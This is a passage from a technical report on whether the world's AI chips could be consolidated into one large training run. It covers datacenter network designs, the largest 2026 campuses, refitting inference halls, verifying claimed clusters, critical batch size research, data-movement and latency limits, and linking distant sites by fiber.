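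Older chips are easier to join in large numbers because their links are slower. At an H100's 400 gigabits a second, the same switch has 128 ports, and three tiers of switches can join 524,288 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s on a three-tier 400-gigabit Ethernet network, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers. It probably needed only about a fifth of that capacity.

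### Ways past the limit

| Design, at 800 gigabits a second per chip | Chips at full bandwidth | Switches on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, 64 ports | 2,048 | 3 |
| Two tiers, 64 ports, eight separate rails | 16,384 | 3 |
| Three tiers, 64 ports | 65,536 | 5 |
| Two tiers, eight parallel planes | 131,072 | 3 |
| Three tiers, 128 ports | 524,288 | 5 |
| Four tiers, 64 ports | 2.1 million | 7 |

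*Parallel planes* are the main recent change. The design by Araujo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chipmakers, divides each 800-gigabit connection into eight of 100 gigabits, each going to a separate network. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits has 512 at 100 gigabits, so the two-tier formula gives 131,072 chips. For the same bandwidth, this design needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as a three-tier network. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) gives about the same limit for two tiers and 16 million chips for three.

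The drawback is complexity. Data can easily overload a 100-gigabit link, so the network card has to spread each transfer over a hundred or more paths, and the receiving card has to accept the pieces in any order. Araujo and colleagues built this into recent cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Rewiring a hall full of older cards probably wouldn't give the same benefit.

Using larger switches is simpler than adding a fourth tier, but it means buying new hardware throughout the network. Doubling the ports on each switch quadruples the number of chips a two-tier network can join, and multiplies the number by eight in a three-tier network. Adding a fourth tier can allow a site to keep its existing switches, but every chip then needs two more optical transceivers (the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back), and the longest path passes through seven switches.

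A network built from *rails* needs fewer switches because it leaves out some connections. If each server has eight chips, the first chip in every server connects to one rail, the second chip to another, and so on. Data for a chip on a different rail first crosses the fast links inside a server. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* describes using this design despite a slight loss of performance when the software doesn't carefully avoid traffic between rails.

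Another way is to give up full bandwidth between distant groups. Meta's network for over 100,000 GPUs provides only 1/2.8 of full bandwidth between zones and between buildings, up from 1/7 in the network that trained Llama 3. In the trillion-parameter example, an all-reduce that ran entirely between zones would take about 2.2 seconds instead of 0.8, nearly as long as the computation. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta copes with the lower bandwidth by placing each copy of the model within one zone or building, so that only gradients have to travel further. Each of Meta's updates at that scale also takes about 20 seconds, which leaves more time to exchange the gradients.

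*Optical circuit switches* redirect light from one fiber to another without reading the data. They can be cheap. *ACOS* (2026) puts the switches for a 16-GPU cluster at $125.50 per GPU, well below the price of one 800-gigabit transceiver. But each path connects only two endpoints until someone changes it. Lockwood notes that a change takes about ten seconds in Google's fourth-generation TPU pods. That is fast enough to regroup chips between jobs or bypass a broken machine, but far too slow to direct each message. For a consolidated run, the main benefit is that operators could regroup the chips in a hall without sending technicians to move cables.

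### Google's pods and Nvidia's racks

Google's training chips have a much larger scale-up domain. A TPU 8t pod joins 9,600 chips in a *3D torus*, a grid in which each chip connects to six neighbors and the edges wrap around. This suits regular exchanges between neighbors, but messages between distant chips must cross many links. In an 8 × 8 × 16 block, the farthest chip is halfway around the ring in each dimension, so a message to it crosses 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 links. If a full pod were arranged as 20 × 20 × 24, the longest path would be 32 links.

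Torus networks aren't clearly cheaper than tiered ones. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) concludes that tiered networks cost less overall, unless the price of a switch rises faster than its number of ports.

Google's large pods reduce the traffic on the scale-out network. According to Lockwood's notes on multicluster training, Google trained its first Gemini models with one copy of the model in each pod of 4,096 chips, so only data-parallel traffic passed between pods. An Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, and a copy of a very large model may need many racks. More of the traffic inside each copy then has to cross the scale-out network, so a weak network does more harm to an Nvidia cluster.

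Google joins the pods with Virgo, a two-tier network with parallel planes. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, say it can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods. A TPU 8t performs 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers and half as many with 8-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly 3.2 H100e. One Virgo network could therefore join about **430,000 H100e** at full bandwidth. Gupta and Mugazambi also say Google's software can now train on more than a million TPUs in a single cluster. That would take at least eight Virgo networks, and they don't describe a run of that size.

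### The largest sites in late 2026

Several campuses now have about a million H100e each. The power figures below are for November 2026 and come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The compute figures are Epoch AI's June projections for dates that have since passed.

| Site | Computing power supply | H100e | Chips and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 820,000 | Mainly Amazon Trainium; Amazon's own network |
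| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1.1 million | Nvidia Blackwell; probably Ethernet, like Colossus 1 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1 million | Nvidia Blackwell; probably two tiers with parallel planes |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | below 824 MW | 740,000 | Nvidia Blackwell; two-tier Ethernet |

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first three is uncertain. The figure for Colossus 2 fits Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 81,000 H100e. If that is 7% of Colossus 2's total, Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio was also due to reach a million H100e in October.

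The chips on a campus of a million H100e may not all be in one cluster. Epoch AI usually requires the buildings of one data center to be less than 10 km apart, but notes that they "may or may not be networked together". Several customers may also share the chips, as SpaceX, Anthropic and the software company Cursor do at Colossus 2. Microsoft comes closest to claiming that a whole site is one cluster, since it says that each Fairwater data center runs a single cluster.

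The largest runs with published details are much smaller. OpenAI has pretrained on 75,000 GPUs at once, according to Araujo and colleagues. If these were all Blackwells, they would equal about 190,000 H100e, or a sixth of Colossus 2. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's training system on 98,000 GPUs spread over several buildings. Nvidia says xAI trained its Grok models on the 100,000 Hoppers of Colossus 1 (Converge Digest). Labs now publish little about their training, so larger runs have probably taken place. But the public evidence only supports a synchronized run on roughly 100,000 chips, and doesn't show that one network can join a million H100e.

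### Why inference halls often can't pretrain

Chips that serve users can be the same model as those in a training cluster. Microsoft, for instance, has been installing more than 100,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs around the world for inference, in the same 72-chip racks that people use for training (Converge Digest). The differences are in the network around them:

- **Fewer network cards.** A Colossus 1 server has eight cards for its eight GPUs, plus a ninth for ordinary traffic. An inference server may have only the ninth.
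- **No dedicated training network.** Users' requests, stored data and gradients then all compete for the same links.
- **Smaller groups.** A copy of a model that serves users needs anything from one server to a few racks, so the owner has little reason to pay for full bandwidth across the hall.

If eight GPUs share one 400-gigabit network card, each gets about 6 GB/s. The 40 GB exchange in the trillion-parameter example would then take 6.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the computation. Even if the two overlapped perfectly, the chips would be idle more than 60% of the time, and utilization would fall from 40% to 15%. Traffic within each copy of the model would reduce it further.

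Newer inference halls may be much better connected. Very large models now need several servers to answer a single request, so operators have a reason to buy faster networks. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* says the company joins its racks of recent Nvidia chips into full-bandwidth groups at 800 gigabits a second. A hall like that might need only an extra tier of switches to connect the groups. Nobody publishes how many inference halls have each kind of network, and this is one of the largest unknowns in estimating what consolidation could achieve.

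### What a refit takes

Suppose an inference hall has 32,768 H100s in 4,096 servers, each with a single network card. Rails are the cheapest way to join them, with eight separate two-tier networks of 4,096 chips each. At 400 gigabits a second and full bandwidth, the hall would need:

1. 32,768 network cards, if the servers have free slots for them
2. 768 switches with 128 ports each, plus space, power and cooling
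3. up to 131,072 optical transceivers, or fewer if short copper cables connect the servers to the first switches
4. 65,536 cables
5. software that keeps most traffic on its own rail.

Racks of 72 chips that already have a fast network card for every chip need only switches, optics and cable. Servers with no free slots for these cards may be easier to move to another building or to use for work that doesn't need the network.

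If 100 technicians each install and check 50 cables a day, the cabling takes about 13 days. They also have to open every server, and some of the new links won't work. Khashab and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, say the network may be the hardest part of a new site to start quickly. Construction dust, for example, gets into the optical connectors and makes links drop out or corrupt data.

Colossus 1 was built in 122 days and was ready to train 19 days after the first rack arrived, but its builders had new equipment, a design made for training and no customers to move out. For an occupied hall, a reasonable guess is one to three months of work after the parts arrive. Getting the parts could take longer, because every new AI data center needs the same switches and transceivers, though a government could use rated orders to get priority.

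### How to test a claimed cluster

Someone who wants to know whether 100,000 chips really form one cluster should start with an all-reduce across all of them. The usual measure is *bus bandwidth*, which adjusts for the number of participants so that testers can compare the result with the speed of the hardware:

**bus bandwidth = (data per chip ÷ time) × 2(n − 1)/n**

Here *n* is the number of chips in each all-reduce group. If each group has one chip from every server, the fast links inside the servers can't inflate the result. All the groups should run at once. If each chip contributes 20 GB and the operation takes 0.44 seconds, the bus bandwidth is about 91 GB/s, which is good for a 100 GB/s network card and impossible for a 50 GB/s one.

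A weak network can still score well on an easy test. Araujo and colleagues report up to 92 GB/s per card on 42,000 GPUs, but each machine in that test exchanged data only with a neighbor. Averages can also hide slow connections. Khashab and colleagues paired GPUs so that all traffic had to cross the upper switches. On ordinary Ethernet, the median pair reached 300 gigabits a second but some pairs fell to 25, and in a synchronized run every GPU has to wait for the slowest pair. On Nvidia's own system, 99% of pairs reached at least 377 gigabits a second. Nvidia ran this test on its own product, using 64 servers, so a buyer should repeat it at full scale.

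The next check is utilization during real training. For the trillion-parameter model, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization process about 6.6 million tokens a second, and 300,000 should process about 20 million. If an operator claims 300,000 chips but trains at 6.6 million tokens a second, the extra 200,000 are adding no throughput. The test should last for days, because a few slow chips can hold back the whole run. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes a ByteDance run in which utilization fell from 40% to 30% before engineers found and removed the slow machines.

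A site's power draw could give an outsider a rough indication of whether its chips are working on one large run. In a synchronized run, the chips compute and pause together, so the site's electricity use rises and falls with them. With thousands of separate jobs, these swings would mostly average out. A steady draw doesn't rule out a large run, though, because operators can smooth it. Microsoft, for example, fills the pauses with extra work and uses energy storage to protect the grid.

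The tester should also fix the batch size in advance. A larger batch gives each copy of the model more computation between exchanges, so chips can show high utilization even on a poor network. But beyond the critical batch size, most of that extra computation does little to speed up training.

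## Batch size and communication delay as limits on one run

Even with a perfect network, only a limited number of chips could usefully train one model. Updates must happen in order, so extra chips can help only with the work within each update. Engineers can use more chips by enlarging the batch, up to the critical batch size, or by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, until the chips spend more time moving data than computing.

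### Gradient noise and the useful batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Going from 100 respondents to 1,000 makes a poll much more accurate, but going from one million to ten million hardly changes the result. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives a formula for these diminishing returns.

Let *G* be the true gradient over all the data. A batch of *B* examples gives an estimate that equals *G* on average, with random error whose variance shrinks as 1/*B*. If the model takes a step of size ε along this estimate, the expected fall in loss is

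**ε|G|² − ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)**

Here *H* describes how sharply the loss curves, and Σ describes how much gradients vary from one example to another. The first term is progress, and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best step size, the expected fall is

**ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG**

*B_noise* is the *gradient noise scale*. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than *B_noise*, but adds almost nothing when the batch is much larger.

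Suppose the noise scale stays constant during a run. The number of steps is then *S* = *S*min(1 + *B_noise*/*B*), where *S*min is the number needed with an enormous batch. The number of examples is *E* = *B* × *S*, and its minimum, with a tiny batch, is *E*min = *S*min × *B_noise*. It follows that *S*/*S*min − 1 is *B_noise*/*B*, and *E*/*E*min − 1 is *B*/*B_noise*, so

**(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1**

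The *critical batch size* is *E*min/*S*min. At that size, both brackets equal 1, so the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

| Batch, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Data and compute, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

A developer who goes from the critical batch to one ten times larger uses 5.5 times the compute to save 45% of the steps.

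McCandlish and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, a language model, and agents that played Atari games and Dota 2. The critical batch ranged from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for the full Dota game, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within about a factor of ten. In most tasks the noise scale grew tenfold or more during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same.

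### What later measurements found

The shape of the trade-off has held up better than the method for predicting the critical batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the usual predictor, a simplified noise scale, was too low by several orders of magnitude for OLMo, a family of open language models. The simplification assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language models. Researchers now measure the critical batch size directly.

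Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on public web text. They retuned settings such as the step size for each batch size, and counted the steps each model took to reach a target loss. Enlarging the model and its data together tenfold roughly tripled the critical batch size. Enlarging the model tenfold while holding the data at about 3 billion tokens raised it by only about 22%. Enlarging the data alone had about the same effect as enlarging both, so most of the growth comes from the data.

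They define the critical batch as the size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with a small batch. By the formula above, that size is a fifth of the critical batch that McCandlish and colleagues define, so comparisons that ignore the difference are wrong by a factor of about five.

Under the scaling law of Zhang and colleagues, the critical batch size in tokens is a constant times *D*^0.47, where *D* is the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the constant as 22.91, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives 17.75. Because the critical batch grows more slowly than the data, a run on 100 times as much data can use a batch almost nine times as large but needs over eleven times as many steps.

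Merrill and colleagues used a method that takes less compute. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the critical batch size, above which the loss began to worsen. It started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The two models gave similar curves, which supports the finding that model size has little effect on the critical batch size. A plateau is hard to reconcile with a critical batch size that keeps growing as roughly the square root of the data, and Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the two results are compatible.

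They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that started small and doubled twice. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. This approach could suit a consolidated run, which could start on the first available chips and enlarge the batch as more arrive. In *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, Li, Bu and Xu (2026) calculated the best schedule, which improved compute efficiency by 6 to 15% in tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the learning rate (the step size) stays constant, the batch should start at half its average size and grow steeply near the end, but a constant batch is best if the learning rate falls steadily to zero.

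Other researchers look for the *optimal* batch, the one that gives the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data. By the formula of McCandlish and colleagues that would always be the smallest batch possible, but in practice very small batches do worse. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a law to hundreds of existing runs and compared it with three earlier ones. For 180 trillion tokens, an amount that would suit a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, the four laws give very different answers:

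- 18 million tokens (for text in sequences of 2,048 tokens)
- 78 million, from Schaipp's own law
- 80 million, from a law fitted to the same runs as Schaipp's
- 550 million, from a law published by the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

Schaipp also finds that using a batch size between about half and twice the best one wastes at most 5% of the compute.

Zhang and colleagues' scaling law gives a critical batch size of 90 to 115 million tokens for the same amount of data. This is a long extrapolation, since by the usual rule their largest model would have needed only about 24 billion training tokens, roughly 7,500 times fewer than assumed here.

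### How the optimizer changes the critical batch

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam, the usual choice for years, adjusts the step separately for each parameter. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update across its directions. Schaipp and *Turbo-Muon* (2025) both cite evidence that Muon tolerates larger batches than Adam. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tried batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens on a run of 10.4 billion tokens, and the losses differed by at most 0.004. Zhang and colleagues' law would put the critical batch for that run at about a million tokens.

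*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP did best at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens but came third at 2 million, where Shampoo did best. The paper also tested more than 200 rules for adjusting Muon's settings as the batch grows. None worked well for both language models and image classifiers, so a team that gets ten times as many chips can't rely on a formula to retune its run.

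Their most useful experiment for a consolidated run tested why large batches hurt. Partway through training, they raised the batch size sixteenfold, which made the loss worse. They then kept the small-batch updates in 768 of the model's 85 million directions, the ones in which the loss curves most sharply. This removed 35 to 59.5% of the added loss over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. If a few directions cause so much of the harm, a better optimizer might raise the critical batch size a lot. However, these runs used only 1.7 billion tokens, and keeping small-batch updates in some directions is a diagnostic method that saves no time.

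### A model of data movement

The other way to occupy more chips is to cut each update into smaller pieces. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated how far developers can take this. They treat a language model as a stack of blocks, each with two large weight matrices, because multiplying matrices is most of the work. Their main assumptions are:

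1. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling. Compute then grows with the square of the number of parameters.
2. The batch is about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's, and grows with the sixth root of compute. That gives 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
3. The number of layers grows slowly with model size.
4. The chips sit in eight-GPU servers on a single network, and none of them ever fails.
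5. The run lasts three months.

A simulator then tries every way of splitting the work by data, by layer, within layers and by expert, and picks the fastest.

Under these assumptions, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 100 times the compute, so it needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same three months. But the work that chips can share efficiently at any moment grows only about twelvefold, because updates and layers have to run in sequence. Each chip's share of each matrix multiplication is therefore eight or nine times smaller.

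Small pieces of work are inefficient because they require more data movement per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows each takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers. If *d* halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data movement falls only to a quarter. An H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic needs matrices with about 900 rows for the arithmetic to take as long as the data movement. With smaller matrices, the processors spend part of their time waiting for data. The same constraint applies across the network, where the links are slower, so the pieces have to be much larger.

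Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that H100 utilization starts to drop noticeably, which they define as falling below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, at about **2 × 10²⁸ FLOP**. At 40% utilization, a run of that size would need about 6.4 million H100s. The threshold for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia increased processor speed more than memory and link speed.

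A run can exceed this limit, but utilization then typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Under the cube-root rule, eight times as many chips run at half the utilization and do four times as much work in the same time, so the run is faster but less efficient.

### The latency wall

*Latency* is the delay before an operation delivers its result, however little data it involves. Unlike bandwidth, latency does not improve when the owner adds more links. Each update has to pass forward and then backward through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, so it can't take less than

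**4 × number of layers × delay per multiplication**

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds for the delay, which covers starting the multiplication on a chip and passing on the result. With 120 layers, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of updates is 20 × parameters ÷ batch size. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can finish training in three months has about 400 trillion parameters. It would need two billion updates of about 4 milliseconds each. Its training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or about **2 × 10³¹ FLOP**, and extra chips don't raise this limit.

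Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simple formulas could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred. One reason is that the largest possible run depends on the *square* of several uncertain quantities:

**largest run ∝ (batch size × duration ÷ (layers × delay))²**

### What would move the limits

Larger batches help the most. According to Epoch AI, utilization starts to drop at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸ if batch size follows the law of Zhang and colleagues. With DeepSeek's more aggressive law, the threshold is 3 × 10³³. The choice between three published batch laws therefore changes the threshold by a factor of more than 100,000.

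Shallower models have fewer sequential steps, so halving the number of layers raises the latency wall fourfold. Zhang and colleagues found that making a model wider or deeper affects the critical batch size about equally, which suggests that a wide, shallow model could still use a large batch. But there is little published evidence on how much quality such a model would lose.

Sparse models, which send each token to only some of their experts, reach 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s before utilization drops. That result depends on the assumption that the critical batch grows with the square root of the number of experts. If it doesn't grow at all, sparsity makes the problem worse, because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch.

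**Faster links** matter most when bandwidth and latency improve together:

| H100 system | Dense model: utilization drops at | Sparse model: utilization drops at |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Every chip on the fastest links | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both changes | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Shorter runs tighten both limits, which matters because the attraction of consolidation is speed. At a fixed batch size and depth, halving the duration cuts the largest efficient run to a quarter. For example, a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run falls to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a six-week run.

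The main hardware change since 2024 is that the fastest links connect more chips. They now join a whole Blackwell rack or Google pod, instead of eight GPUs in a server. The balance between computing and moving data is no better, because a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and twice the network bandwidth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that fast links between H100 servers, which Nvidia already sold for groups of 256 GPUs, would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. A fleet of Blackwells and recent TPUs should therefore stay efficient well beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Most of the millions of Hoppers in the existing stock don't benefit, because they are in eight-GPU servers.

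Latency has hardly improved. The latency measured on the OpenAI and Microsoft network is no lower than the few microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed.

### An example with 180 trillion tokens

Training a dense model with 9 trillion parameters on 180 trillion tokens, assuming that much good text exists, would take about 10²⁸ FLOP. With a batch of 60 million tokens, the run needs 3 million updates, which allows 2.9 seconds per update over 100 days. If the model has 280 layers, as the trend in published models suggests, the minimum delay per update is about 10 milliseconds, so latency is almost irrelevant.

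Dividing the work of one run among all the world's AI chips is hard. If all of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 joined the run, each update would have fewer than four tokens per chip. Each copy of the model spans thousands of chips, so no chip would process a whole token alone, but the ratio shows how little work each would have. At 40% utilization, the run could finish in 100 days with only 2.8 million H100e. An owner using all 16 million would hope to finish in 18 days, which would require an update every half second.

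Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's method gives a rough idea of how many H100s this run can keep busy. By their estimate, an eight-GPU server needs a piece of each weight matrix at least 26,400 numbers wide and high, or its network links hold it up. It also needs to process about 590 tokens at a time, or its memory does. From there:

1. Each weight matrix has about 16 billion numbers, enough for 23 servers.
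2. With 280 layers, one copy of the model occupies about 6,500 servers, or 52,000 GPUs.
3. The layers work like an assembly line. To keep them all busy, each copy needs at least 560 groups of 590 tokens in every update, or about 330,000 tokens.
4. A batch of 60 million tokens is enough for about 180 copies, which occupy **9.4 million GPUs**.

If all 16 million H100e were H100s, the run would have somewhat more chips than it could use efficiently. By the cube-root rule, utilization would fall by about 16%, so the run would take 21 days instead of 18.

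With a batch of 600 million tokens, the same data takes only 300,000 updates, so a 100-day run has 29 seconds for each. Each chip gets 37.5 tokens per update, and the batch could keep 94 million GPUs busy. But the model would come out worse, because a batch this large is well past the point of diminishing returns.

To reach the same loss, the run needs more data. Suppose the law of Zhang and colleagues is right and gives about 100 million tokens here, which corresponds to 500 million by the definition of McCandlish and colleagues. The trade-off formula then gives:

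| Batch (tokens) | Tokens for the same loss | Updates | H100s it can keep busy | Days on 16 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 180 trillion | 3 million | 9.4 million | 21 |
| 120 million | 199 trillion | 1.7 million | 19 million | 20 |
| 600 million | 354 trillion | 590,000 | 94 million | 35 |

Doubling the batch saves about a day. Multiplying it by ten adds two weeks, because the run needs almost twice as much compute. The tenfold batch would save time only if slow links would otherwise leave the chips idle more than half the time, which can happen when sites are far apart.

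### Which limit binds first

Bandwidth would limit a run long before latency did. The ceiling calculated earlier for the world's operating stock, 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, is above the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which utilization starts to drop for a dense model on H100s, but below the 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a sparse one. The latency wall is more than 350 times that ceiling, and the stock would take over five years to reach it if it kept tripling every year. A run on Google's chips alone, or on the chips OpenAI uses, would stay within the bandwidth limit.

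The critical batch size is the biggest uncertainty. If it keeps growing with the data, as Zhang and colleagues found, a run on 180 trillion tokens could use most of the world's chips with modest losses of efficiency. If it levels off at about 17 million tokens, as it did for OLMo, the method above gives only about 2.6 million H100s before utilization starts to fall. That is still more than twice the size of any campus in late 2026, so the links between sites would limit a consolidated run first. These estimates assume that one network joins every chip, but most chips are spread over sites many kilometers apart, with far slower links between them.

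## Linking data centers that are far apart

The largest campuses of late 2026 hold about a million H100e each, so a run that needs more has to use chips from several sites. The project can truck the chips to one place, or leave them where they are and connect the sites with optical fiber.

### Moving chips to one site

Moving 100,000 H100s means moving 12,500 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or some 1,600 tonnes in all. There seems to be no public account of anyone moving that many, so the figures below are rough guesses. They are based on 12 hours of work per server (to disconnect, pack, unload, mount, cable and test it), a crew of 500 working ten-hour days, and damage to 2% of the servers.

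| | Moving 100,000 H100s | Linking them where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 days, plus preparing the new hall | Weeks to months over existing fiber; perhaps a year or more if crews have to dig |
| Labor | 150,000 hours | Network engineers at each site and along the route |
| Breakage | 250 servers, or 2,000 chips | None from handling |
| Extra power at the receiving site | 145 MW | None |

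The trucks and technicians are affordable. But if each chip is out of service for three weeks, a 100-day project loses about a fifth of its computing time.

Power is the harder problem. The old site's electricity supply can't move with the chips, so the new site needs 145 MW of unused power and matching cooling. Owners with that much spare power have usually ordered new chips to use it, and the same power would run Blackwells equivalent to about 173,000 H100s. A million H100s would need 1.45 GW, 40% more than the largest campus's power supply for computing in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the wait for a new grid connection above 200 MW at over 55 months. Even companies buying new chips face this problem. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell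 are working on networks to join clusters across regions.

It can still make sense to move small groups of chips. A few hundred servers in a hall with a poor network could fill empty racks at a better site. Blackwell racks are harder to move, since each weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling. Most installed chips will have to run where they are.

### Keeping distant sites in step

The simplest method is to extend ordinary data parallelism across sites. Each site holds complete copies of the model, and the sites exchange only gradients. Splitting a single copy across distant sites is much harder. Patel and colleagues put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds. If engineers divided every layer of a 120-layer model between the coasts, each update would require at least 240 one-way trips, which would take more than five seconds.

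With complete copies at each site, an update goes as follows:

1. Each site computes gradients on its share of the batch.
2. The chips within a site add up their gradients, so that the site has a single total.
3. The sites exchange these totals and add them together.
4. Each site passes the result to its own chips, and every copy makes the same update.

This is a *hierarchical all-reduce*, and the second step makes it practical. If two sites each held half of the 1,000 copies in the trillion-parameter example, and every copy sent its own two-terabyte gradient, each site would send a petabyte per update. That would take more than 13 minutes at 10 terabits a second (Tbit/s).

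With the totals added up first, the time for *n* equal sites to exchange gradients is about

**time = 2 × gradient size × (n − 1)/n ÷ bandwidth of each site**

With many sites and a two-terabyte gradient, each site sends about 4 TB, or 32 terabits, per update, which takes 3.2 seconds at 10 Tbit/s. Two sites would need only 1.6 seconds, but the time hardly grows after the first few sites. Adding a twentieth makes very little difference unless its link is slower than the others, in which case all the sites wait for it.

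The computation in this example takes 2.4 seconds per update, so a 10 Tbit/s link is too slow. It is only as fast as 25 of the network cards in an H100 cluster combined. There are three ways to lose less time.

**Overlap.** The backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the computation, produces the last layer's gradient first, so the chips can send that gradient while they work on earlier layers. At best, this cuts the time per update from 5.6 seconds to 4. The real gain is smaller because each copy of the model usually processes its data in several pieces, and a layer's gradient is final only after the last piece.

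**Compression.** Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic, and 4 bits would cut the exchange to 0.8 seconds. Rounding loses information, so engineers often use *error feedback*, in which each site saves the difference between what it computed and what it sent, then adds it to a later update. Another method is to send only the largest entries of the gradient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that some researchers have used as little as one bit per number, but not yet at scale.

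A project that needs more bandwidth can lease unlit fiber, with transceivers at each end and amplifiers every 60 to 100 km. A fiber pair can carry 64 wavelengths of light at 400 gigabits a second each, or about 25 Tbit/s, so the 10 Tbit/s link uses less than half of one pair. According to Patel and colleagues, most American metropolitan areas have plenty of unlit fiber because companies lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at once, since digging the trench costs far more than the fiber. Undersea cables often have only 8 to 12 pairs, so adding European sites to an American run would be much harder.

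Distance itself matters less. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so even a coast-to-coast round trip takes less than 2% of the time of a 2.4-second update. This delay would be the main limit if updates took a tenth of a second, but in large runs each update takes a few seconds. Patel and colleagues had expected the delay to become the main limit in the long run, because companies can add fiber but can't speed up light.

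The 10²⁸ FLOP run from the previous section would train 9 trillion parameters on 2.8 million H100e, with an update every 2.9 seconds. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Stargate Abilene in Texas and New Carlisle in Indiana together have about that much compute. A fiber loop joining them might be 4,000 km long, which adds about 20 milliseconds of latency. Each site would send 24 TB per update. If the whole exchange overlapped with the backward pass, each site would need about 100 Tbit/s, or four fiber pairs. With no overlap and a slowdown of at most 5%, it would need about 1,500 Tbit/s, or 60 pairs. Either amount of fiber would cost little compared with the chips. The larger difficulties are that three rival companies operate these campuses and that one of them mainly uses a different make of chip.

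### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI has the most detailed public plan for synchronous training over long distances. It would connect 23 sites in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, in a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Each site would be next to an existing gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. Together, the plants would power about 3.7 million Blackwells, or roughly 9 million H100e.

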